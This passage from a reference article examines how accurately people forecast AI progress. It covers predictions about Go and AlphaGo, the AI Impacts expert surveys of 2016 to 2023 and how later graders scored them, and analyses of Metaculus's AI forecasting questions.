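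He assumed 200 possible moves per turn in Go. Skipping irrelevant lines, as chess programs do, cuts that number to about its square root. A newer technique, null-move pruning, lets the opponent move twice in a row and abandons the line if the position still looks good after a shallower search. Applied repeatedly, it cuts the number to about the fourth root, which is 3.8 for Go. The effective number for Deep Blue, which didn't use null-move pruning, was about 6.2 in chess. A Go machine as fast as Deep Blue could therefore search 12 plies ahead, as Deep Blue had.

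The remaining problem was scoring positions. Hsu estimated that working out which groups would survive might require searching 1,000 to 1,000,000 extra positions for each one the program scored, provided it reused earlier results. Faster hardware had to make up the difference. One modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, 480 such chips would give another factor of 100, and ten years of Moore's law would give a third factor of 100. Together these would make the hardware a million times as fast as Deep Blue, just enough for the top of his range.

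Go programmers objected at once. In a mailing-list thread, *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go* (Shriver, 2007), Erik van der Werf reported that null-move pruning had shrunk his program's search but consistently made it play worse. Magnus Persson's program searched deeper with it but got no stronger. A critic in Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* argued that deciding whether a group survives is as hard as the original problem. Hsu had also written that he did not expect Monte Carlo methods to matter much on the full board. Don Dailey, another programmer in the thread, thought they were the most likely way forward.

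The programmers were right about the method. AlphaGo relied on the Monte Carlo search that Hsu had dismissed and on a learned scoring function that he had not considered. One participant in that 2007 thread anticipated part of AlphaGo's design by asking whether a system trained to predict professionals' moves could narrow the tree search. Coulom replied that Crazy Stone already worked that way.

Hsu was right about the date, though. AlphaGo beat Lee eight years and five months after Hsu's article appeared. In 1990 his team had made the opposite mistake with chess, choosing the right method but predicting a date five years too early. Hsu deserves some credit for his 2007 forecast, because AlphaGo did need far more computing power than anyone had used for Go in 2007, and he expected hardware to be decisive when many others expected human insight to be. But he calculated his factor of a million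 for a different machine, so the close match in dates is partly luck.

### Forecasts between the Fan Hui result and the Lee match

Metaculus opened the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Metaculus, 2015) on 22 December 2015, two months after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui in private. The crowd gave a 30% chance, then moved to 90% once the Fan Hui result was out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). It didn't go to 100% because some forecasters doubted that the match was official enough to count. A 30% chance within a year implies a median wait of about two years, about 9 times the actual wait of 11 weeks. Averaged over the life of the question, the crowd's baseline score was −4.4, slightly worse than the 0 it would have scored by answering 50% throughout.

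The specialists mostly backed Lee. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, first published on the day of the announcement, Schaeffer said he would bet on the human and that the program might succeed "within a year or two". His predicted wait was 8 to 15 times the actual wait, which was again very short. He reasoned from chess, where computers began beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 and took eight more years to beat the champion. David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, also picked Lee, but told Scientific American that Lee would be shocked by AlphaGo's strength. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50% chance.

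Lee expected to win in March but was less sure about a match a year later, according to the Associated Press' *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016). On the eve of the March match, he told reporters he might not win by such a large margin, according to AFP's *Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer* (2016).

The crowds did better than the specialists. On 8 March, the day before the first game, the crowd forecast for an AlphaGo win was 64% on Metaculus and 65% on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site run by the company that grew out of Tetlock's project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later remembered superforecasters giving AlphaGo only about 20%. Both sites take forecasts from anyone, so he may have been thinking of a few individual superforecasters, but neither crowd's recorded forecast was close to that low.

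| Event | Forecaster | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats a professional in 2016 | Metaculus, before the Fan Hui news | 30% | 0.49 |
| AI beats a professional in 2016 | Metaculus, after it | 90% | 0.01 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee | Metaculus | 64% | 0.13 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee | Good Judgment Open | 65% | 0.12 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee | Hajin Lee | 50% | 0.25 |
| Lee wins at least one of the last three games | Metaculus, after two defeats | 25% | 0.56 |

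The last row shows the crowd overreacting to Lee's first two losses. If his chance was the same in every game, a 64% forecast that AlphaGo would win the match gave him about 42% per game. After the two losses, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* was 25%, or about 9% per game. He won one of the three. That win is little evidence about the true probability, but a drop from 42% to 9% is a large change to make after two games.

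Nobody outside DeepMind had good evidence about AlphaGo's strength in March. The public games, played against Fan Hui, were five months old, and Cauwet and Teytaud ranked him only 600th to 700th in the world. They reported that DeepMind's engineers admitted the October version would have lost to Lee but said the current one was much stronger, a claim only DeepMind could test.

### Fitting the Go trend afterwards

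For a reconstructed forecast, the best sourced series is the smallest handicap with which a program had beaten a professional.

Ratings of Go programs from before 2006 are too unreliable to use. The computer-go.info history puts the best programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu, just below 1 dan, but in 2003 Go++ beat a 5-kyu amateur with a head start of nine stones, which suggests programs were much weaker than that. Fotland has warned that older ratings are unreliable because programs seldom played in human tournaments.

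In 2008 the program MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* lists later wins with seven stones in 2009, six by 2011, and four in March 2012, when Zen beat Masaki Takemiya. Crazy Stone also received four stones when it beat Yoshio Ishida in March 2013, and Schaeffer and his colleagues still cited four as the state of the art in July 2014. Programs' ranks on the KGS Go server rose at a similar pace, from 3 dan in 2009 to 6 dan in 2012.

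A least-squares line through these handicaps, one per year, reaches zero at the predicted date when programs would play such professionals without a handicap. But Takemiya and Ishida were past their best, so beating Lee probably required a stronger program. The table allows two extra stones for this difference, which is a guess.

| Results in the fit | Stones gained per year | Line reaches zero | Line reaches two stones beyond | Waiting-time ratio |
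|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 1.10 | 2015.9 | 2017.7 | 0.93–1.4 |
| 2008–2013 | 0.99 | 2016.7 | 2018.7 | 1.2–1.8 |
| 2008–2014 | 0.84 | 2017.9 | 2020.2 | 2.0–3.4 |

Every version gives a date between late 2015 and early 2020, closer than Bostrom's forecast of a decade, although he assumed a similar rate of progress. His ten years at one dan a year implies that programs were about ten ranks behind, while the handicap record in 2014 suggests four to six. Toby Manning, who refereed the Fan Hui match, said that Go players had also expected programs to need about ten more years just to reach professional level, which is short of beating the champion.

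Still, a forecaster in 2014 had good reasons to distrust this line. Progress had slowed, and a fit to 2012–2014 alone would have shown no progress. The series also records the programs' best wins, which overstate their average performance, and the programs ran on very different machines.

### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI technology "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". He concludes that a gradual accumulation of techniques can still produce a sudden jump in a system's abilities.

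The size of AlphaGo's jump depends on which trend line it is compared with. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In its *Historic trends in chess AI*, the notable jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 was worth four years. By the same measure, and with the two extra stones, AlphaGo in March 2016 was between 1.5 and 4 years ahead of the lines above, and eight years ahead of Bostrom's. These are minimum figures, because beating Lee doesn't show how far AlphaGo had passed him. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, equivalent to a gap of about 1,080 Elo points. The chess experiments suggested that games between programs tend to exaggerate such gaps, but 1,080 points is far too large a gap for that to explain.

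Those who see AlphaGo as continuous with earlier progress attribute its apparent jump to hardware. Programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. In 2016, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage charted the AlphaGo team's measurements of playing strength against hardware. Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, interprets the chart as showing that Elo grew at most linearly as hardware grew exponentially. If so, a program suddenly given hundreds of times the usual hardware would jump above a trend line fitted to programs on ordinary machines, even without new ideas.

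Hardware can't be the whole explanation, because Go programmers had tried large machines before. MoGo ran on an 800-node supercomputer in 2008 and still needed a nine-stone handicap. Constantin's reading that returns flatten out also weakens the hardware argument, because a huge machine would then help less. DeepMind reported that its networks, choosing moves without any search, matched the best Monte Carlo programs, which suggests that better methods contributed as well as more computation.

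Research effort is harder to measure but probably mattered as much. The trend from 2008 to 2014 reflected the work of a handful of academics and independent programmers, while DeepMind had a large team and Google's computers. These extra resources help explain AlphaGo in hindsight, but they would have helped a forecaster only if the forecaster had anticipated them. Google's £400 million purchase of DeepMind was public knowledge, but it was much harder to guess that the company would work on Go, and fitting the handicap records more carefully would not have revealed it.

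## The 2016 survey of AI researchers and its 32 tasks

In May and June 2016, about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. Their answers are much better material for judging expert surveys than the scattered remarks about chess and Go. Hundreds of specialists gave probabilities for a fixed list of tasks, including some that AI did not manage on time as well as the ones that made headlines.

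For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences of 2015. They offered payment and left the subject out of the invitation so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be more likely than others to reply. The 352 who replied (21%) were slightly more junior than those who didn't, with an average of 8.6 years in the field compared with 11.1.

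The tasks covered games (winning the World Series of Poker, beating the best StarCraft 2 players), physical work (folding laundry, assembling any Lego set), writing, music, translation and mathematics. Each respondent saw four tasks chosen at random, so the forecast for each task comes from only 24 to 52 people.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year of choosing to, and respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to. They could therefore judge the technology, which they know, rather than company priorities. Although a public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, the lack of one may only mean that nobody tried, which makes the forecasts hard to score.

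### Two forms of the same question

Half the respondents, chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for the chance that a task is feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of estimates are points on the same curve of probability over time, so the two groups' answers should be consistent.

Respondents asked for dates often gave different forecasts from those asked for probabilities. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gives the example of AI composing a song good enough to reach the US top 40. Among respondents who gave dates, the median wait for a 50% chance was ten years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within ten years was 27.5%. If the chance is the same every year, that means waiting about 22 years for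 a 50% chance.

Levermore compared ten tasks and found that the probability form gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. AI Impacts describes the probability form as consistently giving later forecasts, which is a little too strong.

Among the survey's questions about jobs, the gap between the date form and the probability form is widest for AI researchers. The date form gives a 50% chance of automation at 50 years, while the probability form gives only 10% at the same distance. For surgeons, the date form puts a 50% chance at 30 years and the probability form puts it at 50 years. For truck drivers, both forms put it at ten years. Perhaps most respondents already had a forecast for truck drivers but made one up on the spot for AI researchers.

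Grace and her team knew of no good evidence about which form of the question is more accurate, so they combined them. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the number of years at which the average reached 50%. This gives 11.4 years for the song.

As a result, the survey can give more than one forecast for the same task. For an essay that would get high grades in a high-school history class, the date form of the question gives 7 years (2023), while the combined figure is 9.6 years (2026).

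### Levermore's scoring

Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the date form in February 2023, more than six and a half years after the survey. He looked for public demonstrations of each task. Because "feasible" meant that a lab could finish the task within a year, he compared what he found with the probabilities respondents had given for 5.5 years after the survey. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and estimated that respondents had expected about 9.

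For the Brier score, he needed a probability for each task at exactly 5.5 years, but respondents had given only three points on the curve, so he rounded down to the nearest one. If the median forecast was 10% at three years and 50% at ten, he scored it as 10%. Where the chance had not yet reached 10%, he rounded up to 10%. This produced 24 forecasts of 10%, seven of 50% and one (poker) of 90%.

The result was 0.19. He then tested whether other forecasts would have done better, by making every wait 1.5 times as long, by making every wait shorter by the same factor, and by shuffling the forecasts between tasks. All three did worse. (His summary swaps the scores for the longer and shorter waits.)

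The last column of the table is this reference's own calculation, which uses his verdicts but interpolates linearly between the respondents' three points instead of rounding.

| Forecasts | Levermore's score | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|
| As respondents gave them | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Shuffled between tasks | 0.31 (one shuffle) | 0.27 (average of all shuffles) |
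| The same 28% for every task | – | 0.22 |

Levermore's rounding makes almost no difference to the respondents' own score, although he thought it treated them unfairly. Without rounding, their score improves on tasks such as writing simple code, where their probability rises from 10% to 24%, and worsens on the video game Angry Birds, where it rises from 50% to 80%. The comparisons change more, because the respondents' timing still beats the stretched and compressed versions, but by 0.03 instead of 0.07 or 0.08, which is a small margin on 32 tasks.

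The last row is the more damaging comparison for the experts because it uses only the number of tasks they expected, 9 of 32. Giving every task a 28% chance would have scored 0.22, and the experts' views on which tasks were easier improved that score by only 0.03.

Even that small advantage depends on disputed judgments about which tasks AI had done. Levermore at first counted StarCraft as done and explaining an AI's moves in a computer game as not done. He reversed both judgments within days, which raised the respondents' score to 0.21, the same as that of the flat 28% forecast.

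### Alexander's grading

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the same tasks separately, also using the date form, and recorded the year each finished task was achieved. He counted six tasks that came earlier than forecast and six that came later, and concluded that the experts had got the overall pace "just right".

Alexander's list of finished tasks is Levermore's revised list plus the high-school essay. The survey asked for an essay that would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore had not seen a convincing case by February 2023, while Alexander dates it to that year. Adding this task raises the respondents' score to 0.24, against 0.23 for the flat 28% forecast.

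Alexander was most impressed by the essay forecast, because the experts predicted 2023 and he judged that AI reached the milestone that year. The combined figure of 2026 would have been three years late.

His "just right" is fair for the number of tasks AI had done, but not for which ones. Respondents had given eight tasks at least a 50% chance by Levermore's scoring date. According to the revised verdicts, AI had done four of them: poker, sorting long lists of numbers, grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects, and answering simple factual questions. It had not done the other four: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Of the 24 tasks that respondents thought less likely, AI had done six, against about four expected, and most of the six involved language. The overestimate for the first group and the underestimate for the second nearly cancelled out.

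### The ten-year mark

Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of being done within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, and the gradings from 2023 are apparently still the latest to cover the whole list. By Alexander's dates, nine of the 20 were done by 2023. Explaining moves in a game and turning a short video into a 3D model of the scene, two of the other 12 tasks, were also done by then.

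The next table gives our own, more detailed grades for eight tasks. We measured each wait from the start of June 2016 to a public demonstration, or to the middle of the demonstration year if the evidence gives only the year. For tasks that AI had not done by February 2023, the ratio is an upper limit as of that month.

| Task | Forecast wait, date form (years) | Forecast wait, combined (years) | Actual wait (years) | Waiting-time ratio |
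|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | 3 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Write simple Python code | 10 | 8.2 | 5.1 | 1.6–2.0 |
| Explain moves in a game | 10 | 10.2 | 6.5 | 1.5–1.6 |
| Write a good school essay | 7 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 50 | 43.4 | about 10 | 4.3–5.0 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 5 | 6 | over 6.7 | under 0.75–0.90 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 4 | 3 | over 6.7 | under 0.45–0.60 |
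| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 | 5.6 | over 6.7 | under 0.82–0.84 |

Poker is the easiest task to grade, because the program Pluribus beat top professionals in July 2019. Writing simple code is harder to grade. The question described a system that received only a description of what counts as a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, but the language models that could write such code by 2021 had trained on public code, which is full of sorting programs. A strict grader could say that no system has ever done the task as described, though AI can plainly do what the question was meant to test.

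Theorem proving is the largest miss in the table, and its date is the least certain. The task was to routinely come up with and prove, without help, theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the middle of the year its author considered the prediction wrong, then found the case more ambiguous than it had first seemed. One paper would also not show that AI could do this routinely. The uncertainty hardly matters, though, because the forecast was so far out that the ratio would still be about 3 even if the task took until 2031.

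The three late tasks are StarCraft, Angry Birds and folding laundry. DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, ranked above 99.8% of human players in 2019, but it did not overtake the best players or play from a video of the screen, which the question required. DeepMind had little reason to continue after that result. Angry Birds had its own yearly AI competition, but the large labs never seem to have tried seriously. If a big lab could have won within a year of trying, the respondents were right about both games, even though the scoring counts them as wrong. Lack of effort is a less plausible explanation for laundry, since a robot that folds clothes as fast as a shop employee would have obvious commercial value.

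In 2016, AI's visible successes were in games, and several of the survey's game questions cited recent Atari results or mentioned AlphaGo. Respondents may have expected games to keep advancing at the same pace and given too little weight to language, where progress was about to speed up.

### The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023

*Forecasting AI Progress* reports the results of a 2019 survey led by Baobao Zhang, one of Grace's co-authors. It drew 296 usable replies on forecasting and repeated 18 of the tasks, but respondents now said when a task would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible. This makes the forecasts easier to check and should push them later, since nobody can demonstrate a task before it is feasible. Still, the forecasts for 13 of the 18 tasks moved earlier, including by 24.7 years for writing a *New York Times* bestseller and by 29.3 years for matching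 the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates.

The paper also compared the number of tasks AI had completed by 1 January 2022 with the number the experts' answers implied. The 2016 answers implied 3.92, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7, and the 2019 answers implied 1.65. By the paper's count, the actual numbers were two and one respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the test is weak, because any count from one to seven would have agreed with the 2016 forecast. The results slightly suggest that the experts were too optimistic, whereas the language tasks showed the opposite a year later.

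The counts are also disputable. The two finished tasks were poker and beating professional testers at all Atari games. Zhang's team dated the Atari result to March 2020 and credited it to DeepMind's Agent57, but neither Levermore nor Alexander accepts it. Alexander does date three other tasks to 2021, which would raise the count if the test included them.

Atari also shows how much depends on the arithmetic. Grace's team averaged the respondents' curves and got a 50% chance by early 2025. Zhang's team took the median of the numbers that describe each curve and got late 2033 from the same 2016 answers. That difference of more than eight years is larger than most of the forecast errors in the table above. (The 2019 respondents said 2024, about half a year before Agent57.)

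AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in the summer of 2022, with the original wording and a 17% response rate. Alexander compares the two sets of forecasts.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Done, by Alexander's grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
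| Explain moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good school essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | not by 2023 |

The 2022 respondents did much worse. They forecast that AI was five years away from the poker task, although Pluribus had completed it three years earlier. The question may have confused them, since people don't expect a survey to ask about something that has already happened. But Alexander points out that ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and, by his grading, completed five more tasks that the respondents had expected to be four to ten years away. The order in which they expected AI to complete the tasks was also almost unrelated to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

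Alexander's explanation is that respondents choose a number of years away more than a date. Something that sounds hard but possible gets "about six years", whatever year it is. If respondents were choosing dates, their forecasts would have stayed the same from 2016 to 2022 unless there was news. If they were only choosing a number of years away, every forecast would have moved six years later. The median task moved three years later, so the truth seems to be about halfway between. In that case the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because the number of years they usually gave for medium-hard tasks happened to match how far away many of those tasks were.

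This can't be the full explanation. Five of the 32 forecasts moved earlier, three of them by more than a decade: theorem proving by 29 years, the Putnam competition by 24 and writing a bestseller by 14. Respondents reacted to progress on the tasks they had thought hardest, but much less on the easier ones, where their forecasts turned out to be wrong within the next few years.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey in the series, conducted in October 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The survey went to researchers who had published in six venues, up from two, and got 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate. Compared with 2022, forecasts for 21 of the 32 original tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later. The average forecast date moved one year earlier. Since a little over a year had passed between the surveys, the expected wait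 fell by about two years.

Forecasts of human-level AI moved much further. The combined 50% date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in this one. The two forms of the question still produced different forecasts, 17 years away when respondents were asked for a date and 34 when they were asked for a probability.

The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. If the disputed result from mid-2026 counts for the theorem task, the wait was under three years and the forecast was about 8 times as long, a worse ratio than the 2016 survey's. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group ran the survey again in 2024, but by October 2025 it had not published the results.

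## Metaculus, 2019 to 2023: 69 resolved questions on AI progress

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI progress from Metaculus. Unlike the tasks in the surveys of AI researchers, most concerned quantities that someone already tracked, such as a benchmark record. Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 contract with Metaculus for forecasts about machine learning and a further $121,124 for Hypermind, another forecasting company, which ran the same questions in parallel.

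Forecasters made their predictions in three overlapping rounds between December 2020 and April 2021. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion*, $43,500 went to the best forecasters, who had to answer every question in a round to qualify. This kept them from answering only the easy ones.

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer. Javier Prieto graded them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) and sorted them into four categories.

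| Category | Example | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best accuracy on ImageNet, a photo-labelling test, January 2022 | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Compute | Largest training run by February 2023, in petaFLOPS-days | 57,278 | 31,713 |
| Research output | Preprints on language processing in the year to January 2022 | 9,582 | 8,066 |
| Economy | Market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, February 2023 | $1.84 trillion | $1.05 trillion |

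(A petaFLOPS-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10^15 calculations a second.)

Some of the 111 questions had horizons of more than six years, but the 69 that resolved did so only four months to two years after forecasting closed.

### How Metaculus pooled and scored the forecasts

Prieto graded the Metaculus Prediction, a weighted forecast that the site has since retired, rather than the simpler Community Prediction. To make the weighted forecast, Metaculus gave more weight to people with better past scores and then extremised the result, which means moving it away from 50%. The reasoning is that if several people each say 70% based on different evidence, their combined evidence justifies more than 70%. One simple way to extremise is to square the odds, which turns 70% into 84%.

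On a numeric question, each user draws a probability curve over a range of allowed values, and these curves are pooled into one forecast. The log score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the pooled curve's height at the true value to the height of a flat curve, which treats every value in the range as equally likely. Higher is better. For example, if the range is 0 to 100 and the forecast spreads a 30% chance evenly between 60 and 70, its curve is three times as high as the flat one in that interval. If the answer is 65, the score is log₂(3), or 1.58. A score of 0 equals the flat baseline, and −1 means the curve was half as high. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls this baseline "chance", and on a yes-or-no question it is a forecast of 50%.

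A good forecaster doesn't beat this baseline every time. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats a flat guess only two times in three, because the flat guess gives unlikely sums such as 2 and 12 a higher probability and so scores better when they come up.

### One benchmark from forecast to outcome

COCO is a collection of photographs used to test how well programs can find objects and draw boxes around them. Programs get a score from 0 to 100, called box average precision. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2020), 35 forecasters predicted the record score on 14 June 2021. The question opened on 13 December 2020 and closed on 14 February 2021.

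The Community Prediction had a median of 57.5, with half its probability between 57.4 and 57.9. The Metaculus Prediction had a median of 57.36, with half its probability between 57.32 and 57.61. Both medians were close to the record at the time, so forecasters expected almost no change.

About a month after the question closed, a new paper raised the record, and the question resolved at 58.7. The Metaculus Prediction missed by only 1.3 points, but it had given a 97% chance to lower values. Its curve at 58.7 was about a sixth as high as the flat curve, for a log score of −2.61. Prieto found no unusual jump in the record's history and could not explain why forecasters had been so sure.

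The tournament had two more questions about the same record, for January 2022 and February 2023.

| Date of record | Forecasting closed | Median forecast | Middle half | Outcome | Log score | Share of gain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | February 2021 | 57.4 | 57.3–57.6 | 58.7 | −2.61 | about 0 |
| January 2022 | March 2021 | 58.9 | 57.6–62.1 | 63.3 | −2.17 | about 0.25 |
| February 2023 | April 2021 | 63.5 | 60.9–66.2 | 65.4 | −0.17 | about 0.7 |

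The shares assume a starting record of 57.4 for the January 2022 question and 58.7 for the last one, which closed after the new paper. The forecast made furthest in advance was the best of the three. Its forecasters had probably just seen the record improve, and they allowed for much more improvement.

Metaculus also had a nearly identical version of the January 2022 question that left out the word "box". That version resolved as ambiguous, so nobody could score its 25 forecasters.

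### Results by category

Prieto found no bias towards fast or slow progress across all 69 questions. Outcomes should be spread evenly across the forecasts' percentiles if the forecasts are unbiased, and a statistical test did not detect a significant difference from an even spread. But progress was faster than forecast in some categories and slower in others. The averages in the table are this reference's own, calculated from Prieto's figures for each question. A percentile above 50 means progress was faster than forecast.

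| Category | Questions | Faster than the median forecast | Average percentile of outcome | Average log score | Questions that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 20 | 63 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Research output | 17 | 2 | 23 | 1.00 | 14 |
| Economy | 10 | 3 | 37 | 1.21 | 8 |
| Compute | 10 | 2 | 24 | −0.60 | 7 |
| All | 69 | 27 | 44 | 0.70 | 48 |

Compute was the only category where forecasts did worse than the baseline on average, because of two questions about how much graphics performance a dollar would buy. A chip shortage and demand from cryptocurrency miners drove prices up, and by January 2022 a dollar bought a third of the performance the median forecast had implied. Without those two questions, compute averages 0.97.

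Forecasts on benchmark questions beat the baseline on average, but nearly all of the margin comes from four questions that scored above 5. On each of these, forecasters had placed a narrow spike of probability at or very near the answer. The other 28 questions averaged 0.04, which is no better than chance, although the median score across all benchmark questions was 0.63.

One of the four was about the best score an AI would reach in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* by February 2023. The median forecast was about 1.5 million, roughly 34 times the answer of 43,791. The forecast still got a log score of 5.34 because it also had a spike at the bottom of the allowed range, where the answer fell. The log score uses only the height of the forecast curve at the answer, so the large probability on much higher values lowered the score only a little.

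Forecasts of research output were too high mostly because forecasters expected exponential growth in the number of papers to continue, and it slowed.

In Prieto's regression, the gap between benchmarks and each other category was significant. He thought this fit a world where AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while attention and economic effects lag. He also doubted that some of the other measures were very informative about AI. The world's 500 fastest supercomputers, for example, mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines have no graphics chips.

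### Crowd size and horizon

The number of forecasters made no visible difference to the score. Each question had about 25 to 100 forecasters, and Prieto suspects that extra people add very little beyond that point.

He also found that the wait between close and resolution made no difference to scores, but this finding is weak. The 95% interval for his estimate of the effect is −0.002 to 0.002 points per day, so a year's wait could lower a score by up to 0.73 points, more than the average score of 0.70. The simple averages do support him. The 23 questions that resolved about two years after closing average 0.73, and the other 46 average 0.69. Under the posted rules, questions that ran past mid-February 2022 didn't count for prizes, so forecasters did about as well on the questions that couldn't win them prizes.

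The average for all resolved numeric questions on the site was 2.17, three times as high. But many AI questions closed a year or more before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus, and forecasts generally improve as the answer gets nearer. An earlier set of AI questions from 2019 and 2020, answered by top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on its 11 numeric questions and 0.25 on its 23 yes-or-no questions. A score of 0.25 is about the same as giving the right answer a 59% chance every time.

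### The 2021 and 2023 studies

Charles Dillon looked at 64 resolved AI questions for Rethink Priorities in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021). He scored the Community Prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious.

Forty-one of the 69 were yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied that 17.5 of these developments would happen, and 11 did. If the forecast probabilities were right and the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening was 2.5%. Dillon thought this was only weak evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon, because a general slowdown in AI would affect many questions at once, making a low count less surprising.

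The crowd's forecasts on his 16 numeric questions showed no bias, with eight outcomes on the fast side and eight on the slow side. But only two outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast, where eight should have. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would have had about a 0.2% chance of two or fewer, so this crowd was clearly overconfident.

Vasco Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023) used Metaculus's own record, in which the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions and 0.126 on all questions. Grilo called the AI result close to random. He also tested whether 17 features of a question, such as how much its forecast moved, were correlated with the score. Across 33 AI questions, only one feature had a correlation that was significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce.

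Metaculus (2023) replied in May that Grilo's figure covered only some of its AI questions. On all 64 yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. Metaculus added that a perfectly calibrated crowd would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time on questions as uncertain as these. Grilo's own recount in April, *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (2023), gave a similar score of 0.210 for the Community Prediction, compared with 0.248 for a forecaster who uses only the share of earlier questions in the category that resolved yes.

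Metaculus forecasts about AI were better than chance, but much worse than the site's forecasts on other subjects. Part of the gap may be because the AI questions were harder.

For numeric questions, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score. It turns a numeric forecast into many yes-or-no forecasts ("will the answer be below x?") and averages their Brier scores, so a forecast gets some credit for being close. Lower scores are better. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, the Metaculus Prediction 0.103 and the flat baseline 0.172. The Community Prediction, a simple median, did better because the crowd was already overconfident and extremising made that worse. Prieto graded the Metaculus Prediction, the weaker of the two on these questions.

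### Why the direction of the error changed

Dillon found forecasters slightly too optimistic about AI progress, while Prieto found them too pessimistic about benchmarks. These results are compatible because the questions were different.

Dillon's yes-or-no questions lasted a median of 77 days. Most would resolve as no unless someone did a particular thing and reported it in the required way. He gives examples where nobody seemed to have tried, or where a team met the technical target but didn't submit to a journal. Forecasters who consider only whether the technology is ready will overestimate the probability of a yes on such questions.

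Benchmark records have the opposite asymmetry because they can rise but not fall. A forecast close to the current record can hardly be too high, but one paper with a better result can make it too low. Prieto's notes describe this happening on several image benchmarks, where forecasters lowered their estimates as months passed without news, and a better result came out after the question closed.

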